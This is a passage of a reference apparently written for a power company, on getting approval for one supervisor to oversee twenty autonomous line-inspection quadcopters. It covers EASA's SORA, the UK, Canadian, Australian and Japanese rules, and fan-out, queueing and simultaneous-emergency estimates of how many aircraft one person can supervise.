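An operator may run an autonomous operation without a designated pilot, but it must then properly allocate the pilot's tasks and responsibilities for every phase of the flight. The regulation doesn't specify who should receive them. Software can perform a task such as descending when a light aircraft approaches, but it cannot be held accountable to an authority. The sensible approach is to list each of the pilot's duties, the equipment that performs it, and the person in the company responsible for keeping that equipment working.

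The definition is harder to apply when the supervisor is busy. If a quadcopter needs an order within ten seconds while the supervisor is dealing with another one, the supervisor has a button but won't press it in time. Legally, the flight probably still counts as piloted. In EASA's glossary, however, a remote pilot who is not flying by hand monitors the aircraft's course and remains able to change it "at any time". An authority could reasonably ask how one person does that for twenty aircraft. The company would have a better answer if it treated every urgent decision as though the flight were autonomous and kept a pilot for the less urgent ones.

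### One quadcopter through the SORA

Most applicants would use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It comes from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators from many countries. An applicant may use another method if it can show that this meets the regulation's requirements.

EASA adopted version 2.5 in September 2025 but left the material on version 2.0 in force (EASA, 2025), so an applicant should ask which version its authority accepts. Norway, which applies the EU drone rules without being a member, planned to take new applications under version 2.0 only until 31 March 2026, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). Norwegian authorisations last two years. EASA's *Corrigendum to Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) later changed the amendment's number from 3 to 4, so the same text has two numbers.

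The method starts from a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per ten million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace, and one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. EASA chose these targets so that drones would pose no greater risk to third parties than crewed aviation does.

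In the first of the ten steps, the operator describes the flights. In the second, the operator determines the ground risk class from the aircraft's width, its top speed and the number of people below. A quadcopter's width is the diagonal distance between blade tips. If the width is 1.4 metres and the top speed is 20 metres per second, the speed fits the smallest size class but the width exceeds that class's one-metre limit, so the company has to use the next class, for aircraft up to three metres wide.

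The population figure must come from the most densely populated segment of the area where the quadcopter could fly or fall, not from the average along the line. If that segment has 40 people per square kilometre, which EASA's guide associates with small farms, the quadcopter is in ground risk class 4.

In the optional third step, the operator can lower the class through mitigations. The class drops by one point if the drone would not break through the roof of an ordinary house and buildings protect most of the people below. A parachute may lower it by another point. The operator can also claim a point for observing the ground during the flight, but a 1:20 service should be wary of doing so, because if the supervisor is the observer, one person has to look out for people beneath twenty aircraft. This example assumes the company claims no mitigations and stays in class 4.

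Steps four to six deal with crewed aircraft. The air risk class runs from ARC-a, where an encounter is extremely unlikely, to ARC-d. Low flights over rural land, in uncontrolled airspace and away from airfields, normally start at ARC-b. The operator can lower the class by restricting where and when the drones fly, and must manage any remaining risk by detecting and avoiding other aircraft.

For ARC-b, EASA sets a low performance requirement for five functions: detecting the other aircraft, deciding what to do, commanding the manoeuvre, carrying it out and checking the result. Below 500 feet (about 150 metres), EASA expects the manoeuvre to be mostly a rapid descent. The company should leave the deciding and commanding to the aircraft, as in its American waiver application.

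The company might argue for ARC-a, because EASA accepts that crewed aircraft may be absent very close to obstacles. ARC-a would remove the requirement for detect and avoid. But helicopters inspect power lines too, and the authority has to accept that the airspace is empty. ARC-a would not reduce the rest of the paperwork, because ground class 4 leads to the same result with ARC-a as with ARC-b.

In the seventh step, the two classes combine into the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level), which fixes how demanding the remaining requirements are. Class 4 and ARC-b give SAIL III. The result depends heavily on where the line goes:

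| Most people per km² below the flight | Ground risk class without mitigation | SAIL with ARC-b | Evidence about the aircraft's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 3 | II | Authority may accept the designer's statement |
| Fewer than 50 | 4 | III | Authority may accept the designer's statement |
| Fewer than 500 | 5 | IV | Design verification report from EASA |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 6 | V | Type certificate from EASA |
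| Fewer than 50,000 | 7 | VI | Type certificate from EASA |

A dock at the edge of a town could therefore raise the service from SAIL III to SAIL V, and the company would need a type-certified aircraft to photograph the last few pylons. The shelter that buildings give people, combined with a parachute, might bring that stretch back to ground risk class 4.

The eighth step is containment, which means keeping an aircraft that has gone wrong from reaching people outside the planned area. The company has to assess the ground within the distance the quadcopter could fly in three minutes at top speed, or within five kilometres if that is farther. At 20 metres per second, the quadcopter would cover 3.6 kilometres, so the five-kilometre figure applies. Low containment is enough if the average population density there is below 500 people per square kilometre and no crowd of 40,000 gathers within a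 kilometre of the flight.

Even low containment requires the company to show either that no single failure expected during the aircraft's life would carry the quadcopter out of its approved volume, or that it leaves the volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours. If the quadcopter does leave, the flight must end immediately. EASA allows operators to meet this termination requirement through procedures, technical means or both, so a supervisor with a termination button could be part of the arrangement.

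### What changes with twenty

Suppose each quadcopter exactly meets the target of one death per million flight hours. When all twenty fly for an hour, they accumulate twenty flight hours, so the expected number of deaths is:

20 × 1/1,000,000 = 20/1,000,000, or one in 50,000

If the fleet flies four hours a day, 250 days a year, that comes to 0.02 deaths a year, or an average of one every 50 years. A single quadcopter on the same schedule would cause an average of one every 1,000 years. The risk of colliding with a crewed aircraft rises in the same proportion, from one in ten million per flight hour for a single quadcopter to two in a million for each hour the fleet flies.

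None of the SORA tables used to determine the SAIL or the containment level has an entry for the number of aircraft, so twenty quadcopters get the same SAIL III as a single quadcopter.

There is a good case for leaving fleet size out of the SORA's target, which is a rate per flight hour. One quadcopter flying twenty times as long would expose the public to the same total risk as twenty quadcopters. If the SORA set a stricter rate for large fleets, ten companies with two drones each would face an easier standard than one company with twenty, although the people underneath would be no safer. Crewed aviation likewise accepts that an airline with more aircraft will, other things being equal, have more accidents.

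The argument only works if each quadcopter's accident rate stays the same when one person supervises all twenty. If divided attention doubled that rate, the fleet's figure would become forty in a million per hour, and every aircraft would miss the target. The number of aircraft per person matters mainly because it can change the rate for each one, and a SAIL worked out for one closely watched quadcopter gives no information about that change.

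The company can use the definitions in the SORA to raise the problem. EASA treats an operation as in control when the remote crew can manage the situation without putting anyone in immediate danger. If something abnormal happens, such as a motor failing on an aircraft that can still fly, the crew must apply a contingency procedure. A situation that no such procedure can handle, or whose outcome depends largely on luck, is a loss of control. One quadcopter with a weak motor is an abnormal situation that the supervisor can handle, but six at once could be a loss of control if they all need the same person, even though no single fault is serious.

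At the containment limit of one exit in 1,000 flight hours, a person watching one quadcopter for four hours a day would see it leave its volume about once in 250 working days. A person watching twenty would see one of them leave every 12 or 13 working days. The real rate may be far lower, but the supervisor of such a fleet could still face emergencies twenty times as often as the pilot of one aircraft, which is a good reason to have the aircraft end the flight automatically.

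A mobile network failure could cut all twenty command links at once. Shared causes like this don't raise the average number of accidents if each aircraft's accident rate already includes them, but they concentrate the accidents in a few hours.

### What EASA and JARUS provide for fleets and swarms

EASA's SORA text, which it took from JARUS, covers "one or multiple" drones, and a single assessment may cover simultaneous flights. The glossary defines multiple simultaneous operations as flights under a common, centralised management, in which the aircraft operate either relative to one another or independently. The first kind is close to what this reference calls a swarm, and the glossary's example is a swarm performing a light show. The second is close to what this reference calls a fleet.

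EASA's extra advice is mostly for swarms. Where aircraft operate relative to one another, it recommends examining common-mode failures (single causes that affect several aircraft) and adapting the SORA in consultation with the authority, but it gives no formula for doing so. The recommendation doesn't strictly apply to the company's fleet, which flies separate missions, but the company should still examine common-mode failures because its quadcopters share a network, a software version and a supervisor.

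Swarms also put more aircraft over the same people. Each of the company's quadcopters flies over its own stretch of farmland, so a farmer is normally exposed to one of them. If twenty searched one field together, the farmer would be exposed to all twenty, but the ground risk class would be the same.

The current version doesn't cover collisions between drones, but EASA says future revisions will. Until then, EASA expects anyone who flies several drones at once to have a strategy for keeping them apart. For twenty separate stretches of line, the strategy can be as simple as setting boundaries that don't overlap. Separation becomes harder if the software reassigns a grounded quadcopter's pylons to neighbouring aircraft, because two of them may then enter the same stretch.

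Article 11 of the regulation covers more than the tables do. It requires a risk assessment to consider the scale and complexity of the operation, including, where relevant, the amount of traffic that the responsible organisation or person handles. An authority can cite that article when it asks why flying twenty drones is safe, and an applicant who answers only with a SAIL has not addressed it.

### The safety objectives that concern people

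The ninth step gives the operator 17 operational safety objectives, or OSOs, each with a required robustness of low, medium or high. Robustness is the lower of two ratings, one for how well a measure reduces the risk and one for how strong the proof is. At low robustness, a declaration is usually enough. At medium, the operator generally has to supply evidence, and at high, the authority or a body it designates checks the claim.

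These are the objectives that bear most directly on the supervisor and the organisation around them. The SAIL III column applies to the running example:

| Objective | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSO 1: competent operator | Low | Medium | High |
| OSO 8: operational procedures | Medium | High | High |
| OSO 9: trained crew | Low | Medium | Medium |
| OSO 16: coordination within the crew | Low | Medium | Medium |
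| OSO 17: crew fit to operate | Low | Medium | Medium |
| OSO 18: automatic protection from human errors | Not required | Low | Medium |
| OSO 19: safe recovery from human error | Not required | Low | Medium |
| OSO 20: human factors evaluation of the interface | Low | Low | Medium |

"Not required" means that the operator need not show compliance to the authority, although EASA still encourages it to consider the objective.

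The levels would be the same for one quadcopter. At SAIL III, the company could declare its screen suitable after a modest evaluation, even though a 1:20 service depends on that screen far more than a single flight does. It should aim for at least medium on OSO 20, whose detailed criteria matter most when designing the control station. The operator's legal duty to minimise pilot error applies at every SAIL.

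OSO 8 is the most useful objective for testing the ratio, because it requires high robustness at SAIL III. EASA's guidance on procedures calls for clearly assigned tasks, a balanced workload, and provision for fatigue and handovers. The operator must prove that its contingency and emergency procedures work, using flight tests, a simulation it has shown to be valid, or another means the authority accepts. The authority or its designated body then validates the procedures.

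The company could use that process to test its network-failure procedure with all twenty aircraft flying. EASA suggests the Bedford Workload Scale, on which people rate how much mental capacity a task leaves them. The supervisor's rating matters most just after half the fleet has diverted and a helicopter has appeared.

Other objectives cover services and people outside the control room. OSO 13 requires medium robustness for external services at SAIL III, so the company would have to show that the mobile network is adequate for its flights. OSO 16 applies even to a single supervisor at one desk, because the supervisor has to coordinate with technicians who visit the docks. It would matter much more if three people shared sixty aircraft.

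### Getting a ratio onto the authorisation

Operators can request a 1:20 ratio on EASA's application form, which has a field for the ratio of remote pilots to aircraft flown simultaneously. The authorisation template has the same field, so an approved ratio becomes a condition of the operation.

The number of aircraft per pilot may not exceed the limit in the aircraft's flight manual. In EASA's example, the manual describes enough automation for one pilot to control five aircraft, so the applicant would enter 1:5. Unlike the SAIL, this limit depends on how many aircraft a person can handle. The proposed American rule would cap the ratio in much the same way.

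EASA also allows a pool of pilots to share several aircraft, and gives the example of three people for ten aircraft. The operator then needs clear procedures for who is pilot in command during each phase of each flight. For sixty quadcopters and three supervisors, the screen should show the name of the supervisor in command beside each aircraft, and the name should change only when the receiving supervisor accepts the handover.

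EASA recommends that applicants contact the authority early and agree on the risk assessment before they assemble the evidence. That first conversation should cover the ratio of pilots to drones. If the authority wants a trial at 1:5 before it will consider 1:20, the company needs to know before it builds one desk for the whole line. To look for a precedent, the company could ask another operator for the ratio stated in its authorisation, the flight manual's limit and the emergency procedures.

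Flight experience can help an operator expand its permission. In EASA's example, 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control could justify moving from SAIL II to SAIL III, which would allow flights over more people with all other conditions unchanged. The figure follows a statistical rule of thumb that 3,000 independent hours without a loss of control give about 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below one per 1,000 hours. A fleet of twenty would collect those hours in 150 hours of flying, or less than eight weeks at four hours a day. But those weeks would cover only part of a year's weather. Hours flown with one pilot per aircraft would also be weak evidence for operations with one pilot per twenty aircraft, because EASA accepts such evidence only from representative conditions.

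Raising the ratio later would almost certainly be a significant change, so the operator would have to apply for an updated authorisation. A company that expects to make frequent changes could seek a light UAS operator certificate (LUC). Under European Commission rules, an authority may let LUC holders authorise their own operations within agreed terms. The company must run a safety management system, with an independent function that monitors compliance, and must still carry out the risk assessments. It should ask for the terms to specify whether it may change the ratio itself. Otherwise, it might set up the whole system and still need the authority's approval to add a twenty-first quadcopter.

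## Getting approval in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Japan

The United Kingdom and Canada have both made it easier to inspect a power line with one drone flown beyond visual line of sight, but they still treat a second drone under the same pilot as a special case. Japan has published guidance on one pilot flying several drones this way, and in June 2026 it removed the guidance's limit of five drones per pilot. The power company would need a different argument for its twenty quadcopters in each country, but it could reuse much of the evidence.

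### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the EU's drone regulation after Brexit, so the operator and the remote pilot divide their duties much as they do in the EU. The operator needs an authorisation from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which evaluates the operator's risk assessment. The CAA's method for that assessment is UK SORA, an adaptation of SORA version 2.5.

A single quadcopter has good prospects of approval. The UK CAA's *Future of Flight* (2025), a roadmap for flights beyond sight, gives power-line inspection as an example of flying in an "atypical air environment", airspace so close to structures that crewed aircraft hardly ever use it. The CAA does not require detect and avoid there. It expects the drone to send and receive ADS-B position signals, and watching for those signals is the only defence against collision in flight. With twenty drones, software should monitor the signals.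 Outside such environments, flights beyond sight still take place mainly in airspace closed to other traffic, according to the UK CAA's *Concept of Operations* (2026).

The roadmap's next step, planned for 2026, would allow "multiple operators" in the same atypical airspace. This means several companies could use it, for example one after another on the same length of railway. It would not change how many drones each pilot may fly.

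The position on twenty quadcopters is much less clear. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* lists "Multiple Simultaneous Operations" among those that need either an extra application outside the SORA or a policy that the CAA has not yet released. But the next paragraph rules out UK SORA for anything on the list. The company could not tell whether to add a document to its SORA application or take another route. An earlier CAA text had excluded both swarms and multiple simultaneous operations. The CAA scheduled further amendments for 1 October 2026, following its *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (2026), so the company should check the current wording and then ask the CAA in writing.

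EASA and the British standards body, BSI (2023), count both fleets and swarms as multiple simultaneous operations, so arguing that the quadcopters are a fleet and not a swarm would not help. The UK CAA has separate guidance for swarms, but it covers only rotary-wing drones within visual line of sight.

In a reply to an information request, the UK CAA said the largest single swarm it had authorised under that guidance had 2,000 aircraft. It had invoiced two hours of work for each of the initial applications it listed, whether the swarm had 200 aircraft or 2,000. Like American light shows, these swarms are a weak precedent for the power company.

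UK law does not forbid the 1:20 arrangement. The UK CAA's *Delivering Scalable UAS BVLOS in the Specific Category* accepts that existing rules already permit one operation with several drones "when demonstrably safe", though not at scale. The CAA's plan for expansion starts with one pilot per drone. Applicants would want to know what counts as "demonstrably safe", but none of the 69 titles on the CAA's list of drone publications is about multiple simultaneous operations.

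Under the CAA's UK SORA, an operation enters a loss of control state when an automatic failsafe starts, even if the drone is still inside its approved volume. Read literally, this means a mobile network failure that sends all twenty quadcopters home on stored instructions would count as twenty losses of control, even though every aircraft behaved as designed. The remote crew must then either carry out emergency procedures with support from automation or support the automation as it acts, and only the second is realistic at 1:20. The company should ask whether a planned lost-link return counts as a failsafe, because the answer could multiply the number of emergencies in its safety record.

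The authorisation would also list each volume of airspace in which the drones may fly. The operator can't add others without the CAA's approval, and the CAA may limit the number of locations. If the company expects to move some of its twenty docks, it should request approval for the alternative sites at the start.

British trials have so far concentrated on airspace and the approval process. Airspace reserved for a police drone trial became active on 27 October 2025, according to *CAA unlocks next stage in police uncrewed aircraft trials*, from the aerospace trade association ADS. It was the first area of its type in uncontrolled airspace. In early 2026 the UK CAA took applications for a trial in which a few selected operators authorise their own flights. An operator in that trial might be able to go from five drones per pilot to ten without applying again, but only if the CAA's terms covered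 flying several drones per pilot.

### Canada

Under section 901.40 of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2025), one pilot may fly up to five drones at a time within visual line of sight. The pilot must follow the operating manuals, and the system must be designed to let one control station handle several aircraft. Flying more than five drones at a time, or more than one beyond visual line of sight, requires a special flight operations certificate. The section sets no maximum for certificate holders, so a ratio of one pilot to 20 drones is possible in principle.

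The condition about line of sight is recent. In the Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2019), the allowance of five drones had no such condition, but flights beyond sight generally needed a special certificate anyway. The amended section, which added the condition, took effect on 1 April 2025. Standing rules for some flights beyond sight took full effect seven months later, on 4 November 2025, according to the trade publication sUAS News (2025). Under the old wording, a pilot might then have been able to fly five drones out of sight without any official examining the arrangement.

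Section 901.40 places the duty on the pilot. Its general rule is that "no pilot shall operate" more than one drone, with exceptions. The limit would therefore bind the company's supervisor personally, much as the American Part 107 binds a remote pilot in command.

Canada also tests the pilot independently. Transport Canada, the federal transport department, sets written examinations for "Level 1 Complex" operations. Pilot Institute wants this sort of test for flight coordinators in the United States. The topics in the study guide, which Transport Canada wrote with industry, include theory of flight and radio procedure. Knowing these topics is useful to someone supervising twenty drones but doesn't show that the person can divide attention among them.

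Canada requires ground visibility of at least three miles for flights beyond visual line of sight, and the drone must stay clear of cloud. An operator can fly in worse conditions if, among other things, a declaration under section 901.194 covers the flight. Fog may fill a valley while the docks on higher ground are clear, so the supervisor would need a visibility reading for each stretch of line, and the software should hold back the affected quadcopters without delaying the rest.

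Section 901.40 does not list the evidence that would justify flying twenty drones. The company could start with the conditions for five drones in sight, by showing that the manuals and the control station allow for several aircraft. An official is unlikely to accept less for twenty drones out of sight. The company could take its other arguments from its two American waiver applications.

### Australia

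Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) also relies on individual approvals. A commercial operator generally needs an operator's certificate and pilots who hold a remote pilot licence. It needs further approvals to fly beyond visual line of sight and to have one pilot control several drones at once.

Delivery drones have flown over Australian suburbs for years, so CASA has experience with fleets. Before deciding how many desks to build, the power company should ask CASA what drone-to-pilot ratios it has approved for delivery companies, on what conditions and after what tests.

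### Japan

Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, has published the most detailed guidance of the four countries. MLIT's *無人航空機の多数機同時運航を安全に行うためのガイドライン 第一版* (2025), issued in March, is the first edition of a guideline on operating several drones safely at once. It covers Level 3 and Level 3.5 flights, which are both beyond visual line of sight over areas without third parties. Level 3 flights need measures to keep people out of the area below. Level 3.5 flights need much lighter measures because someone uses the drone's camera to check for people under the route. The guideline excludes light shows and Level 4 flights, which are over populated areas. The first edition also excludes formations in which the pilot controls a leader and the other drones follow, so it applies more to fleets than to swarms.

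The first edition applied to ratios of up to 1:5. In June 2026, Jiji Press' *Japan Lifts Upper Limit on Drones Operated by One Pilot* (2026) reported the end of that limit. The ministry had written in the first edition that it was not restricting higher ratios, and that operators could fly them after an individual examination. PwC Consulting's *ドローンの多数機同時運航の普及拡大に向けた安全管理要件の策定* (2026), a set of slides from a state-funded research project, records two such flights while the limit was still in place, a 1:8 delivery trial in December 2025 and a 1:10 surveillance trial in March 2026.

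The ministry set the limit at five drones per person because, in the flights it studied, people used onboard cameras to look out for other aircraft and for anyone below, so each extra drone added another picture to check. An operator that had flown at 1:5 told the ministry that more drones might exceed what a person could monitor with current methods. Flights at that ratio had caused no safety problems. The ministry acknowledged that its judgement was qualitative and that the right number would vary with weather and radio conditions. The evidence for choosing five over four or seven is weak, but the difficulty of monitoring more drones is a sound reason to have a limit.

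A rough calculation shows how quickly the checking adds up. Suppose each quadcopter crosses three farm roads during a half-hour flight, and the supervisor must watch its camera for 20 seconds at each crossing. If no two crossings overlap, the time needed is:

5 drones × 3 crossings × 20 seconds = 300 seconds, or 5 minutes

20 drones × 3 crossings × 20 seconds = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes

At 1:20, road crossings alone would take up two thirds of the flight. The ministry recommends staggering takeoffs, landings and crossings, which stops them from coinciding but doesn't reduce the total time they take. The company would also need to plan routes with fewer crossings, or show that software can do the checking.

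The second edition removed the number, but the reason for it still applies. Monitoring by human eyes remains the general rule, according to MLIT's summary of the changes, *無人航空機の多数機同時運航を安全に行うためのガイドラインの改訂概要*. Operators must therefore verify that their safety measures still work as they add aircraft in steps. The ministry asks for particular caution with Level 3.5 flights, where someone has to look for pedestrians. Operators need individual permission to replace human monitoring with new technology.

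The ministry expects the pilot to handle a drone with a fault while monitoring the others, and to cope when several have faults at once. Training must include desk exercises and real flights, with the number of drones rising gradually. The second edition adds practice in working with assistants and flight managers. It also requires a plan and enough staff to handle several failures at once. The power company could meet much of this with a trial that increases from five drones to ten and then twenty, repeating the same network failure at each stage.

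The first edition also suggests precautions for three events: losing track of what the drones are doing, losing control of one, and two of the operator's own drones coming too close together. For each event, the ministry lists ways to prevent it and ways to limit the harm. For example, a pilot could mistake one drone for another, so the control screen should show each aircraft's number, and the pilot should point to the drone and name it before giving a command. The ministry also suggests landing healthy drones early when a fault elsewhere leaves too many to watch. But PwC Consulting's risk scenarios include a drone hitting an unnoticed obstacle during an emergency landing, so the power company should send healthy quadcopters to their docks whenever they have enough battery.

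The ministry recommends that only organisations able to take all the safety measures fly this way, and it asks them to decide in advance who has authority when something goes wrong. It suggests, for example, that a different person take over a faulty drone while the pilot watches the rest. A Japanese ratio of 1:10 can therefore involve several people, so anyone citing it as a precedent should count the assistants as well as the pilots.

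For repeated Level 3 flights, the ministry aims to give permission within a day if the operator cites its earlier application. A Level 3.5 operator first agrees with the ministry on a written declaration of its methods, after which permission also takes about a day. The power company would have to defend its ratio in that declaration. In *ドローンの多数機同時運航を安全に行うためのガイドラインを改訂* (2026), MLIT's press release on the second edition of its guidelines for simultaneous drone flights, the ministry names infrastructure inspection as one of the uses it wants to make cheaper, but the largest trial it illustrates has ten drones, half as many as the power company would be asking to fly.

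### How the regimes compare

The table compares these rules with those of the United States and the European Union. The limits are on the number of drones per pilot, or per flight coordinator under Part 108.

| Regime | Who answers for the flight | Licence or approval | Numerical limit | Who sets the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Part 107 | Remote pilot in command | Pilot certificate and two waivers | One without a waiver | FAA, in each waiver |
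| US, proposed Part 108 | Operator, through its operations supervisor | Permit or certificate for the operator; no pilot certificate | No general limit | Manufacturer states a maximum; operator justifies its figure; FAA reviews it |
| EU | Operator and remote pilot | Operational authorisation | One in the standard scenarios; otherwise no general limit | Flight manual states a maximum; operator proposes a figure; authority approves it |
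| UK | Operator and remote pilot | Operational authorisation, with separate treatment for several drones | No general limit | CAA, case by case |
| Canada | Pilot | Special certificate for more than one drone beyond sight | Five within sight; one beyond sight without the special certificate | The regulation, then Transport Canada case by case |
| Australia | Certificate holder and remote pilot | Operator's certificate, pilot licence and specific approvals | Confirm with CASA | CASA, in the operator's approval |
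| Japan | Operator and pilot | Flight permission | None in the guideline since June 2026; previously five | Operator, after tests in steps and subject to permission |

The biggest difference is in how the limit on drones per pilot is set. Canada's fixed limit of five is easy to understand and enforce, but it applies equally to drones that need constant watching and drones that need almost none. The British regulator can account for that difference because it decides case by case, but a company might have to buy its equipment before it knows its limit. In the EU and Japan, much depends on figures from the manufacturer or the operator. They have the best data, but they also benefit from a high ratio, so the authority has to examine the tests behind the figures.

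Ratios well above 1:20 already exist. PwC Consulting's slides list 1:32 for the delivery company Wing and 1:40 for its competitor Zipline, both in the United States. Their pilots intervene in little besides the launch. A drone delivery company in Ireland is approved for 1:4, although its pilot sees camera pictures only during the delivery. Skydio, an American drone maker, has a waiver for 1:8, but the highest Skydio ratio PwC Consulting found in use was 1:4.

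Wing and Zipline reduce the risk of collision by flying near major airports, in airspace where crewed aircraft must broadcast their positions. The airspace around a rural power line usually has no such requirement. PwC Consulting also found that the American companies had no common standard for proving safety. Each used its own method, usually a mixture of simulation and flight tests. The power company can cite the 1:40 ratio to show that a regulator may accept a high one, but it would still have to show how its quadcopters avoid a crop-spraying aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position.

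## Deciding how many aircraft one person may supervise

The power company can use three methods to calculate how many quadcopters one person can supervise. With the same assumptions about the aircraft, they give limits of 41, 28 and 13, so the planned ratio of 1:20 looks cautious by the first two methods and unsafe by the third. The lowest figure should usually set the limit, because only the third method allows for an event that affects every aircraft at once.

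Assume that each quadcopter needs the supervisor's attention twice an hour, for 45 seconds each time. The supervisor may have to decide whether a picture shows a cracked insulator, or whether an aircraft with a weak battery should return. The 45 seconds cover finding the aircraft on the screen, understanding the problem, giving the order and checking the result. Both figures are illustrative, and the company would have to replace them with figures from its own trials.

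### Fan-out: 41 aircraft

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can carry on usefully without attention. The time the person then spends on it is the interaction time. If a quadcopter can fly alone for 30 minutes after each 45-second interaction, the supervisor can deal with 40 others before it needs attention again:

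1,800 seconds ÷ 45 seconds + 1 = 41 aircraft

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, developed the related idea of neglect tolerance to work out how much time a robot and its interface leave the operator for running other robots. That time depends heavily on what the robot is doing. A quadcopter hovering beside a pylon with a doubtful picture can wait several minutes for attention and lose only battery charge, but it can hardly wait at all if a helicopter is approaching. An average of 30 minutes doesn't show that difference.

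The company could also calculate interaction effort from the number of robots a person keeps active and how long each stays active, as Olsen and Wood do in *Fan-out*. Suppose a supervisor in a trial keeps only 25 quadcopters working, and each stays active for 30 minutes per instruction. Dividing 1,800 seconds by 25 gives 72 seconds of effort per interaction, not 45. The extra 27 seconds may be time that a stopwatch misses, such as deciding which aircraft to look at next.

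*FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality control table for drone fleets, describes fan-out as the measure researchers use to estimate how many drones one person can control. But 41 is a theoretical maximum, reached only if the supervisor is busy every second of the hour and the aircraft need help one after another.

Real aircraft sometimes need help at the same time, and then some of them wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting to the fan-out equation. An aircraft may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, because the supervisor needs time to get reoriented after switching, or because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs anything. In their simulation, the waits cut the predicted number of aircraft by as much as 67 per cent, and failure to notice was the largest cause.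 If each quadcopter waits 45 seconds on average, the calculation becomes:

1,800 ÷ (45 + 45) + 1 = 21 aircraft

This is a little harsh, since a supervisor who keeps one aircraft waiting is often doing useful work on another, but it shows how quickly the figure of 41 falls.

### Queueing: 28 aircraft

Queueing theory estimates the wait instead of assuming it. The starting point is utilisation, the share of the supervisor's time that handling events takes up:

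utilisation = number of aircraft × events per aircraft per hour × handling time in hours

For twenty quadcopters, that is 20 × 2 × 45 seconds, or 1,800 seconds of work in every 3,600, which is 50 per cent. If events arrive at random and handling times vary in the way the simplest queueing model assumes, the average wait is:

wait = handling time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

At 50 per cent, the average wait is 45 seconds. The next table gives the results for other fleet sizes.

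| Aircraft | Utilisation | Average wait | Events that wait over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 15 seconds | 3% |
| 20 | 50% | 45 seconds | 13% |
| 28 | 70% | 105 seconds | 31% |
| 36 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds | 69% |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit | All, eventually |

Increasing the number of aircraft by 40 per cent, from 20 to 28, more than doubles the wait. At 40 aircraft the supervisor never catches up, so a fan-out of 41 is not a sound basis for staffing.

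The average wait also doesn't show that, under the 1:20 plan, the supervisor would take more than 33 seconds to get to roughly a third of events. A light aircraft and a quadcopter can close a two-kilometre gap in 33 seconds, so the company can't rely on the supervisor to start the avoiding manoeuvre.

Human-factors researchers often treat 70 per cent utilisation, meaning that an operator is busy 70 per cent of the time, as a ceiling. The figure is associated with Cummings and Guerlain's *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), in which 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them in flight. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles, and Cummings and Guerlain proposed 70 per cent utilisation as a threshold for predicting such a decline.

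That is decent evidence that people perform poorly long before they are busy all the time. But the experiment tested only three workloads, on one urgent military task, so it is weak evidence for 70 per cent rather than 60 or 80. In the queueing formula, the wait grows faster and faster as workload rises, with no sudden change at 70 per cent. A company that wanted average waits under a minute would have to stop at about 57 per cent, or 22 aircraft.

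The utilisation calculation also counts supervisors as idle while they scan the map for trouble, though scanning takes effort and is how people find problems that raise no alert. The company could set aside a fixed share of each hour for scanning. If that share were 20 per cent, and scanning and events together could not take more than 70 per cent, 50 per cent would remain for events, which would bring the limit back to twenty aircraft.

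Sharing aircraft among several supervisors shortens the wait for attention. If three people share sixty quadcopters and any of them can take the next event, the same kind of model gives an average wait of about 7 seconds instead of 45, although each person is as busy as before. This is a good argument for 3:60 over three separate desks at 1:20, provided that the handovers work.

### Everything at once: 13 aircraft

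Suppose a line of thunderstorms reaches the valley an hour early, with all twenty quadcopters in the air. The supervisor has to choose a safe landing place for each of them. At 45 seconds each, that takes:

20 × 45 seconds = 900 seconds, or 15 minutes

If every aircraft has a 10-minute battery reserve, a supervisor who spends 45 seconds on each can deal with only 13 of the 20 (600 ÷ 45) before the batteries run out. The other seven come down wherever they are. Even 13 is optimistic, because the 13th aircraft gets its order with only 15 seconds of battery left. If a quadcopter needs two minutes to reach its landing place, the supervisor has eight minutes to give orders, which is enough for ten aircraft.

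Storms, software faults and airspace closures can affect many aircraft together, which queueing theory misses because it treats the events as unrelated. If the mobile network fails, the supervisor can't send any orders until the link returns, and may then face a burst of work when all twenty aircraft reconnect.

It's worth staffing a control room for the worst afternoon of the year, even though the whole fleet will rarely be in trouble at once. If the company loses two quadcopters a year to faults in single aircraft, it would lose seven more in one such afternoon, possibly with people underneath. A ratio that works only on quiet days would also fall short of the proposed American rule, which covers emergencies.

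More reliable aircraft would not help either. As the next table shows, halving the number of routine events doubles the queueing limit and nearly doubles the fan-out, but it does not make a storm that affects every aircraft easier to handle. A company whose safety record steadily improves could keep assigning more aircraft to each person on the basis of utilisation while becoming less able to handle such a common emergency.

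| Assumption | Fan-out | Queueing limit at 70% | Simultaneous event, 10-minute reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two events an hour, 45 seconds each | 41 | 28 | 13 |
| One event an hour, 45 seconds each | 81 | 56 | 13 |
| Two events an hour, 90 seconds each | 21 | 14 | 6 |

The company has three practical ways to raise the third figure. The cheapest is a group command. If the supervisor spends one minute sending fifteen quadcopters back to their docks with a single order, then handles the five whose docks are already in the storm, the job takes 4 minutes 45 seconds. But a mistaken group order would go to all fifteen aircraft.

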